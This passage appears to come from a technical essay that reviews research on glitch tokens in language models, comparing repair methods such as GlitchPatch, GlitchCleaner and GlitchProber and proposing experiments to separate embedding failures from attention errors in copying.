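The most informative results come from models with separate input and output tables, because there the edit doesn't change the output embeddings. GlitchEdit fixed 59% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 60% in Qwen3.8-27B, which is fairly good evidence that poor input embeddings contributed to those failures. It isn't conclusive, because the new embedding might also lead the model to write the string in smaller tokens, which would avoid using a bad output embedding. GlitchEdit fixed 66% in Gemma-4-31B, but that model has a shared table, so the edit changes both embeddings and the result can't separate their effects.

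It is less clear why the mixture helps. An average of neighbors contains nothing specific to the glitch token, and if α is 1, two tokens with the same neighbors get the same embedding. The successful mixtures may keep enough of the original vector to identify the token, which would mean the vector already contained that information in a form the model couldn't use. Or they may gain information from neighbors with similar spellings, as "rastructure" might from "Infrastructure". The values of α that worked best would help distinguish these explanations.

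The original paper emphasizes safety rather than copying. Tang and colleagues report that GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe answers to prompts with glitch tokens from 96.36% to 2.87%. A model can become safer without reading the token correctly, so the result is weak evidence about copy errors.

### Adding an adapter

GlitchCleaner leaves both embedding tables unchanged. Fan and colleagues add a small correction to two weight matrices in the feed-forward blocks of later layers, where they found the largest differences between glitch tokens and normal ones. Each matrix W becomes

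W_new = W + λAB

A and B are narrow matrices that the program trains while the rest of the model stays fixed. Their product has rank 4, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the model is unchanged for all other prompts.

In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, this repaired 4,210 of 4,743 glitch tokens. The switch indicates only that some glitch token is present, not which one, and the corrections begin at layer 19. The adapter can give thousands of different correct answers only if the vectors it receives differ from token to token, so the input embeddings of the repaired tokens can't have been identical. They may still have been nearly random vectors that the original model had never learned to interpret.

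The adapter may also have memorized the answers, because Fan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same glitch tokens and prompts. Based on the size of Llama 2 7B's matrices, the adapter's corrections contain about 1.2 million numbers, or roughly 250 per glitch token, which leaves plenty of room for memorization. When the researchers trained the adapter to state token lengths instead, it succeeded on 92% of the tokens that the model had previously got wrong. The model can't copy a length from the prompt, so it must have either worked out the number of letters or memorized the answer.

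Results from other prompts suggest that memorization isn't the whole explanation. In Tang and colleagues' test, GlitchCleaner raised the share of exactly copied sentences from 39.5% to 53.8%. But Tang and colleagues measured a fix rate of only 68% in Llama 3.1 8B, while Fan and colleagues had reported 95%. Counting only repetition failures doesn't close the gap, because it slightly lowers GlitchCleaner's average over the ten models, from 70.7% to 68.3%. The different prompts probably explain some of the gap, but the two groups also trained their own versions of the adapter on different sets of glitch tokens.

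Fan and colleagues attribute the success of fine-tuning to glitch tokens being essentially untrained. The repair alone doesn't show this, because training on correct answers can remove many kinds of consistent error, including a habit of translating a word or completing a fragment.

### Deleting merge rules

A simpler idea is to stop the tokenizer from producing glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues tried deleting the merge rules that create them, so that the same text is split into smaller tokens. This repaired 37% to 41% of the glitch tokens, but it broke so many normal tokens that the total number of glitch tokens rose.

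Removing the rule for a fragment can also break normal tokens built from it. For example, the tokenizer uses "rastructure" as a step in building "Infrastructure", a normal token. Without the rule for the fragment, it can't build the whole word, and the model receives a familiar word in unfamiliar pieces. Similarly, in the four-word sample from the first section, deleting the rule that joins e and s would make "est·" unreachable, so "newest" and "widest" would be split into smaller pieces.

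Tang and colleagues then avoided this damage by splitting only the glitch tokens that remained after normal tokenization. These are the fix rates for three ways of choosing the pieces:

| Pieces | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two tokens that BPE merged | 38.4% | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| Single characters or bytes | 47.6% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Chosen by GlitchPatch | 85.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

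About half of the glitch tokens still failed after being split into single characters or bytes. This suggests that their own embeddings were not the only problem, because the model no longer uses those embeddings after the split. Unusual tokenization can itself cause errors, as the "Infrastructure" example shows, and spelling or counting may be difficult for some strings however the tokenizer splits them.

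LiteToken, Sun and colleagues' program for removing leftover BPE fragments, also keeps the merge rules. It splits each leftover token in the prompt, then re-merges the pieces without using any leftovers. For example, it turns " cor" and "ruptions" into " corruption" and "s". Sun and colleagues report that existing models can often use the resulting tokens without fine-tuning. This supports the idea behind GlitchPatch, although LiteToken chooses tokens by frequency, not by whether a model fails to copy them.

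### Choosing other tokens for the same text

GlitchPatch searches for a different replacement for each glitch token. A string of n characters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, one for each way of placing cuts between characters. For the 11 letters of "rastructure" that is 1,024, though a real vocabulary contains only some of the necessary pieces. The program handles each glitch token in five steps:

1. **List the alternatives.** It draws a graph with a point at every boundary between bytes and an arrow for every normal token that fits between two points. Each route from start to end spells the same text. Ghosh and Jyothi use a similar graph to pick random tokenizations.
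2. **Rank them.** Each route gets a score based on how often its pieces and pairs of neighboring pieces fail in a few short tests, plus a small penalty for length. The program keeps the best eight routes that add no more than eight tokens.
3. **Test them.** A candidate must pass one test each of repetition, spelling and length. The program then compares it with the original token on 12 other prompts. Failing a prompt that the original passed costs at least twice as much as fixing one that the original failed.
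4. **Confirm the winner.** The best candidate must pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up.
5. **Substitute.** When a user sends a prompt, the tokenizer works as usual, and the program replaces each glitch token that has an approved alternative.

The program doesn't change the model's weights or any prompt without glitch tokens, so a normal token tested alone can't start failing. Tang and colleagues' regression rate of 0.00% confirms that the program works as designed, but it isn't evidence about the cause of the errors.

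The choice of pieces in step 1 and the ranking in step 2 matter most. When the program considered only pieces from the original BPE merges, the fix rate in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 73.8%. When the ranking ignored how well neighboring pieces worked together, the rate fell to 81.7%. Choosing by the ranking score alone, without testing the complete routes, lowered it only to 85.3%. The improbable bigrams described earlier also suggest that neighboring tokens matter, since normally harmless tokens can fail beside an unfamiliar neighbor.

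GlitchPatch can't repair 1,473 of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens (5%) because they are single bytes or other short basic units with no usable alternative. Only a change to the model could repair these. Another 5.6% had alternatives, but none improved on the original by enough. Among tokens with alternatives, the fix rate rises from 85.4% for those with one to three to 98.7% for those with more than 50, perhaps simply because there are more candidates to choose from.

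The fix rate on repetition failures alone is more relevant to copying, and it averages 82.2%. The benefit was smaller in the sentence test, where the share of correct copies rose from 39.5% to 65.7%, and the repair eliminated about 43% of the failures. Each sentence contains 15 to 25 tokens, so the model may have miscopied a token other than the glitch token. A control group of sentences without glitch tokens would show how many failures the glitch tokens caused.

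These results need independent confirmation. *GlitchPatch* is a preprint, and five of its six authors also worked on GlitchEdit. The GlitchPatch team ran all four repairs itself, using its own earlier definition of glitch tokens. Both rival methods did better in their own developers' tests, with average repair rates of 50.06% in *GlitchProber* and 86.88% in Fan and colleagues' paper. Those tests used other models and prompts, so they don't contradict the new figures, but they make the exact ranking less certain.

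### Separating reading from writing

If GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" in the prompt with "ra" and "structure", an induction head can promote those two tokens in turn, and the model never has to write "rastructure" as a single token. The substitution bypasses both the original token's input and output embeddings, so a successful copy doesn't show which one caused the original error.

Researchers could separate the two by controlling the tokens in the prompt and the answer independently:

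| Token in the prompt | Tokens allowed in the answer | If only reading fails | If only writing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Any | Fails | Usually fails |
| In pieces | Any | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Whole | Any except the whole token | Fails | Can succeed |
| In pieces | Only the whole token | Can succeed | Fails |

GlitchPatch corresponds to the row with pieces in the prompt and any tokens in the answer, where both kinds of failure disappear. A more informative test would leave the glitch token in the prompt and block it in the answer. If the model then wrote the right string in pieces, it must have read the token. LiteToken blocks leftover tokens in the answer by removing their output embeddings, but it also splits them in the prompt, so it too changes reading and writing together.

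In the test with pieces in the prompt and only the whole token in the answer, the induction head would promote the pieces, so even a normal token could get a low score. Researchers would have to run the same test on normal tokens as a control and compare the scores.

Two other experiments by Tang and colleagues provide evidence of reading failures, because the model doesn't have to write the glitch token in either. In one, they placed each glitch token in a passage of about 200 tokens and measured how well the model predicted the 32 tokens after the glitch token. GlitchPatch reduced the prediction loss by an average of 3.8%. Those 32 tokens were the same with and without the repair, so a bad output embedding for the glitch token can't explain the improvement. The model evidently got more useful information from the pieces than from the original token.

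In the other experiment, models answered questions about people or things whose names contained a glitch token. The share of relevant answers rose from 43.7% to 69.3%. Another language model rated the answers, and its ratings matched human ratings on 94% of a sample of 50. Some answers may have had to repeat the name, which slightly weakens this evidence. Both results are averages, so they show that reading problems exist but not how many glitch tokens have them.

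The repair made almost no difference on standard benchmarks. GlitchPatch changed the tokens in 489 questions across the ten models, but only seven answers changed between right and wrong. Most answers probably didn't depend on the exact token. The models may also have handled many of these tokens well enough in context, even though they failed a test of repetition, spelling or length.

### Severe cases among many mild ones

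The high fix rate is also weak evidence that GlitchPatch can repair severely under-trained tokens, because they may be a small minority of the glitch tokens. Even if they made up 1% of the vocabulary, the top of Land and Bartolo's typical range, Qwen3.8-27B would have only about 2,480 of them. GlitchPatch fixed 25,770 of the model's glitch tokens and left 3,681 unfixed, so all the severely under-trained tokens could be among the failures.

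GPT-4 had no trouble with " SolidGoldMagikarp", which its tokenizer splits into common pieces. GPT-4 was also trained differently from the earlier models that failed on the string, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that an under-trained token can be easy to repair if its pieces are well trained. Single-byte tokens don't have this advantage because they can't be split further. A separate fix rate for tokens that magikarp has confirmed as under-trained would show whether GlitchPatch works as well on severe cases as on mild ones.

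## Do under-trained tokens and ordinary strings fail for the same reason?

A model may return " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and "prios" as "priors". Both errors replace an unusual string with a familiar word, but their causes may differ. If they shared a cause, the same attention heads would carry the token, the copy would fail at the same step, and the same change to the model would fix both. Similar wrong answers don't establish a shared cause, because reading failures, writing failures and position errors can all produce them.

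### Arguments for a shared cause

How well a token is trained is a matter of degree. In OLMo, Land and Bartolo found that their embedding indicators followed training counts across the whole range, not only among the rarest tokens. If a token that never appeared in training has useless embeddings, one that appeared a few hundred times may have slightly poor ones. Some everyday copying errors could then be mild cases of the same defect.

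A gradual defect could still produce a sharp boundary between tokens a model can repeat and tokens it can't. With two candidate tokens, the correct one has a probability of 99.3% when its logit is 5 nats higher than the other's, and 0.7% when it is 5 nats lower. Most of that drop happens between 2 nats higher (88%) and 2 nats lower (12%).

Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model on an artificial task that includes copying. For example, given "dog is happy" and the query "dog", the model had to fill in "happy dog dog". Its vocabulary had 10,000 entries, some far more common than others. After normal training, the model did well overall but almost always failed on the rarest words and on random vectors it had never seen.

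They then trained the model again, resetting the embedding table to random values at regular intervals during the first part of training. The resets prevented the model from relying on what it had memorized about each word, so it had to learn a method that worked for any vector. Afterwards it handled both rare words and unseen vectors almost perfectly. Increasing weight decay tenfold had little effect.

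Rare and unseen tokens responded to the same intervention, as we would expect if their failures shared a cause. But both kinds of token are poorly trained, so the result doesn't extend to common tokens in a confusing order. The result also comes from a small model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right.

When a model always picks the most probable token, every error it makes involves another token outscoring the correct one. The fact that both kinds of copying error happen this way therefore can't help decide whether they have the same cause.

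### Arguments against

In most models, the embedding indicators form a separate peak near zero, which suggests that severely under-trained tokens are a distinct group rather than just the far end of a gradual scale. Severe failures are also concentrated among the tokens with the lowest indicator values. In OLMo, about one in six of these tokens failed Land and Bartolo's test, compared with about one in 3,000 of the others. The test's strict 1% threshold makes this contrast sharper than it would be for milder failures, so the contrast doesn't rule out a gradual cause. But it does suggest that severe under-training explains few of the errors on other tokens.

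Position errors are harder to explain by a shared cause. In the small models that Guo and colleagues trained, long runs of one letter contained the same tokens as the random strings, yet most types of model copied the runs far less reliably. A poor embedding can't explain why a model copies a token correctly in one string but loses its place in another.

Retokenization results also suggest, though less clearly, that the two kinds of failure have different causes. Replacing a glitch token with other tokens for the same text repairs many failures, while splitting ordinary text in unusual ways tends to cause errors. However, most of the glitch tokens in the repair experiments were probably not under-trained, so the contrast may be better evidence about mild failures than about severe ones.

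On this evidence, models plausibly miscopy rare tokens for the same reason as unseen ones, but that reason is unlikely to explain why they miscopy well-trained tokens in repetitive strings.

### Inside a model that fails

*GlitchProber*, published in 2024, offers the most detailed comparison of what happens inside a model when it succeeds or fails at repeating a token. The researchers studied Llama-2-7b-chat in four steps:

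1. They asked the model to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, always picking the most probable next token. It failed on 6,425 of them (20%).
2. They picked 6,425 of the successful tokens at random.
3. They recorded the model's attention weights and the values inside its feed-forward blocks as it processed each prompt, before it had written any of its answer.
4. They compared the two groups layer by layer.

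The feed-forward blocks in this model compute two sets of numbers, which the researchers call the gate and the data, and multiply each gate value by the matching data value. A small gate value therefore suppresses the data, as when a gate value of 0.1 reduces a data value of 3 to 0.3.

The attention weights for normal tokens were mostly low and smoothly distributed. Those for glitch tokens were more scattered, though only some attention heads showed a large difference. The gate and data values also differed. When reduced to two dimensions, the values for normal tokens formed a dense cluster, while those for glitch tokens were widely dispersed.

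The comparison between layers uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group. If one group has attention weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and the other has 0.7 and 0.9, the values must move by 0.6 and 0.7, so the distance is 0.65. The distances were larger in the later layers, roughly 19 to 31 in a model with layers numbered 0 to 31.

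Two other models showed similar differences:

| Model | Attention weights for normal tokens | Attention weights for glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Mostly low, with a smooth distribution | Scattered |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Mainly 0 to 0.2 | Concentrated between 0.8 and 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Around 0.5 | Around 0.7 |

The ranges for Qwen and Mistral come from example distributions, so they don't describe every head. High attention also doesn't necessarily mean that retrieval succeeded. Feucht and colleagues note that heads can attend to unimportant tokens, such as the marker at the start of a prompt, so a weight close to 1 may mean that a head had nothing to retrieve. Interpreting the numbers requires knowing which position received the attention.

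The internal differences separate the two groups only moderately well. GlitchProber's detector trains a classifier on them, then checks each suspected glitch token with the same repetition prompt, which guarantees perfect precision. Without that check, the average F1 score over five models fell from 0.86 to 0.52. In Llama 2 the score was 0.61, better than the 0.33 from labeling every token a glitch token.

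### Cause or side effect

These differences don't show what caused the failures. A model computes its answer from its last layer, so if Llama 2 is about to respond to one token with an apology and repeat another, its late layers must differ between the two, whatever went wrong earlier.

The increase in later layers may also partly reflect scale. Wasserstein distance grows with the size of the numbers, so larger feed-forward values in later layers would increase it even if the relative difference stayed the same. This objection doesn't apply to the attention weights, which always lie between 0 and 1. Feucht and colleagues found that heads that copy single tokens are more likely to appear in late layers, so some of the attention differences could come from failed copying. *GlitchProber* doesn't identify copying heads, so whether they contribute to the differences remains unknown.

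The researchers picked the normal tokens at random instead of matching them to the glitch tokens by frequency, length or script. If glitch tokens are more often punctuation or pieces of foreign words, that may explain some of the differences.

Most of the 6,425 glitch tokens that GlitchProber found are probably not severely under-trained. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 such tokens in the base version of the model, and even all 639 candidates they tested would be only a tenth of the 6,425.

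*GlitchProber* compares failures with successes, which is its main limitation for determining whether under-trained tokens and ordinary strings fail for the same reason. The relevant comparison is between failures on under-trained tokens and failures on well-trained ones.

The repair experiment is more informative because it changes the model's internal values instead of only observing them. The researchers looked for feed-forward values that were above 1 for over 99% of a sample of normal tokens, and for values that were above 1 for none of them. When the model processed a glitch token, they added β to the usually high values and divided the usually low ones by α. With β = 1.5 and α = 4, a usually high value of 0.4 becomes 1.9, and a usually low value of 2 becomes 0.5.

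In Llama 2, the method made these changes only in layers 19 to 28, because editing the layers closest to the output made the repair less effective. It left attention unchanged to avoid disrupting the relations between tokens. It repaired 63% of the model's glitch tokens.

A simpler version used β = 1.5 and α = 4 for every token in every model. It still repaired 59% in Llama 2, though only 13% in Mistral. These constants contain no information about any particular token, so the model must already have had enough information to identify the tokens it then repeated correctly. Its earlier failures on those tokens therefore can't have been complete reading failures.

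The repair also shows that late feed-forward values can affect whether a copy succeeds, but not that the problem began there. Suppose a poor input embedding weakens the retrieved signal and lowers the right token's score by 2 nats. Any later change that raises the score by 2 nats will make up for the loss, even though the problem began in the embedding.

GlitchProber's changes also weakened other abilities. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 41.7%, and the share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 10.3%. Fine-tuning on 3,000 repetition examples reduced the MMLU score much further, to 22.9%. A useful control would be to apply GlitchProber's changes to copy errors in rare spellings and repetitive strings. If they repaired those errors just as often, they would probably be helping copying in general, not correcting a defect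 specific to glitch tokens.

### Studies of individual steps

Several studies have tested part of the copying process, but none appears to have tested the same steps on both kinds of failure.

Anand and colleagues come closest to testing the input embedding alone. They gave language models arguments of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", in which the correct next word is Z. The terms were normally single letters, but in one version they replaced X with a random vector. The correct answer was still an ordinary letter, so a poor output embedding for X couldn't cause an error.

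Anand and colleagues ran this test on versions of Pythia-1.4B saved at different points in its training. Accuracy with ordinary letters kept improving until it was almost perfect, but accuracy with a random vector for X rose early in training and then fell below chance. They suggest that models lose an early ability to handle unfamiliar tokens, and that this may explain glitch tokens.

They also restored the ability by fine-tuning GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia articles. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors and reset the embedding table to its original values after every step. Accuracy with a random X rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters stayed at about 93%. Normal fine-tuning on the same text didn't help. The embedding table didn't change, so the improvement must have come from the rest of the network.

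This is good evidence that a model's difficulty with unfamiliar vectors depends on how its other layers use them, but weaker evidence about copying. The scoring compared Z only with Y, which is what an induction head would promote if it matched the two occurrences of X and copied what followed the first. An accuracy of 2% could therefore mean that GPT-2 matched the repeated vector but copied the wrong term. Random vectors also differ from the near-zero embeddings that weight decay produces in some models.

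Some attention heads work against copying, which may be another shared cause. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely and "war" more likely. This behavior accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

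In a repetition test, the right answer is always a token that has already appeared. If suppression of such tokens reduces the right token's lead by 2 nats, the model still copies correctly when the original lead was 3 nats but makes an error when it was only 1. Suppression could therefore contribute to failures with both rare spellings and under-trained tokens.

The head may matter less for under-trained tokens, though, because it acts on tokens that earlier layers already predict. If those layers never predict the under-trained token, the head has little to suppress. For 85% of GPT-2's vocabulary, a token the head attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. It would be worth checking whether the other 15% includes many under-trained tokens. McDougall and colleagues didn't test exact copying, so their results don't show how many copy errors the head causes.

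Suppressing heads also complicate experiments that disable other heads. Suppose a copying head adds 6 nats to the right token's logit and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 2. Disabling the copying head removes the 6 nats, but the suppressing head then stops subtracting its 2. The logit falls by only 4, so the experiment underestimates the copying head's contribution. In one task with GPT-2 Small, suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this kind of compensation.

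Feucht and colleagues directly identified the heads that copy ordinary tokens, but they excluded under-trained tokens from their experiments as a confound. If 1% of the vocabulary were under-trained, a string of 100 tokens drawn uniformly from it would have a 63% chance of containing at least one under-trained token.

Testing the same heads on under-trained tokens would require measuring logits instead of probabilities, because an under-trained token's probability may stay close to zero even if a head raises its logit considerably.

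### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would change one step of the copying process at a time and compare the effects on the two kinds of failure. OLMo v1.7 7B would be a good model to test because its training data is public, it stores input and output embeddings in separate tables, and Land and Bartolo have confirmed 191 severely under-trained tokens in it.

To compare the two, researchers would collect failures on under-trained tokens and on well-trained tokens, in both rare spellings and repetitive strings. They should match the failures by string length, error position, and the gap between the logits of the right and wrong tokens. Otherwise, an under-trained token that trails by 14 nats might look different from a rare spelling that trails by 1 nat only because the first failure is more severe.

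Each token needs new embeddings of its own, not ones borrowed from another token. If the source contains the input embedding of "cat", the copying heads will promote "cat", whatever token the researchers meant to test. The researchers could freeze the rest of the model and train only the token's two embeddings on ordinary sentences that contain it. Those sentences should not be repetition prompts, because training on them might fit the embeddings to the test itself.

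They could then repeat each failed copy with only the new input embedding, only the new output embedding, or both. In a separate run with the original embeddings, they would make the copying heads attend to the correct source position but leave the information at that position unchanged. This table shows what each explanation predicts for an error on the token being tested:

| Explanation | New input embedding only | New output embedding only | Both new embeddings | Correct attention only |
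|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input embedding | Repaired | Still fails | Repaired | Still fails |
| Poor output embedding | Still fails | Repaired | Repaired | Still fails |
| Both embeddings poor | Still fails | Still fails | Repaired | Still fails |
| Attention to the wrong position | Still fails | Still fails | Still fails | Repaired |
| Strong expectation of a common spelling | Still fails | Still fails | Still fails | Little change |

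If the two kinds of failure share a cause, both should match the same row. The existing evidence suggests that most severely under-trained tokens will need both new embeddings, and that fixing errors in repetitive strings will require correct attention. It is harder to predict what rare spellings will need. If weak attention to the source contributes to those errors, correcting it might be enough for the model to copy the rare spelling.

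The experiment would need controls, because retraining a token's output embedding could repair the copy even if the original embedding was good. For example, if the right token has a logit of 12 and its rival has 12.9, making the right token's output embedding 10% longer raises its logit to 13.2, which is enough to repair the copy. The researchers should check that the new embedding doesn't make the model write the token where it doesn't belong. They should also retrain the embeddings of tokens that the model already copies correctly and check that those copies still succeed.

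An under-trained token can also cause an error on the token after it. These errors need a separate score because correct attention might fix them, even though it can't fix errors on the under-trained token itself.

### Glitch tokens as test cases

Copy failures are easy to collect using glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues found 146,079 vocabulary entries that failed the repetition test in the ten models they tested. Failures on random strings can be much harder to collect, because the best models copy a few thousand characters almost without error.

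Glitch tokens are a reasonable choice for studying poor embeddings or ways to repair them. Severely under-trained tokens are especially useful because researchers can confirm the defect from training counts and embeddings, then check whether a method finds it. These tokens can also help researchers test whether a diagnostic experiment, such as the one above, distinguishes reading failures from writing failures.

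Under-trained tokens are a poor substitute for ordinary strings in research on how well a model keeps its place, or how often it will miscopy a hash or a name. Mixing the two can hide both causes of failure. Suppose half of the failures in a sample come from poor input embeddings and half from wrong attention. If a new input embedding repairs 90% of the first group and none of the second, the overall repair rate is 45%, so a good remedy for one of two problems looks like a mediocre remedy for a single problem.

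The results also depend on how researchers select the tokens. Tang and colleagues tested five models on a sample of glitch tokens in three practical tasks: answering questions about a name, copying a sentence and completing an identifier in program code. The models completed all three correctly for 29.3% of the tokens. Researchers who want failures that persist across prompts should select tokens with one set of prompts and measure the errors with another.

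Researchers should confirm that the tokenized prompt contains the intended token. They should report results for tokens with clear signs of under-training separately from those for all other glitch tokens.

Researchers can study position errors without glitch tokens, because long runs of a single letter cause many of these errors in leading models. They can easily adjust the difficulty by changing the length of the run.
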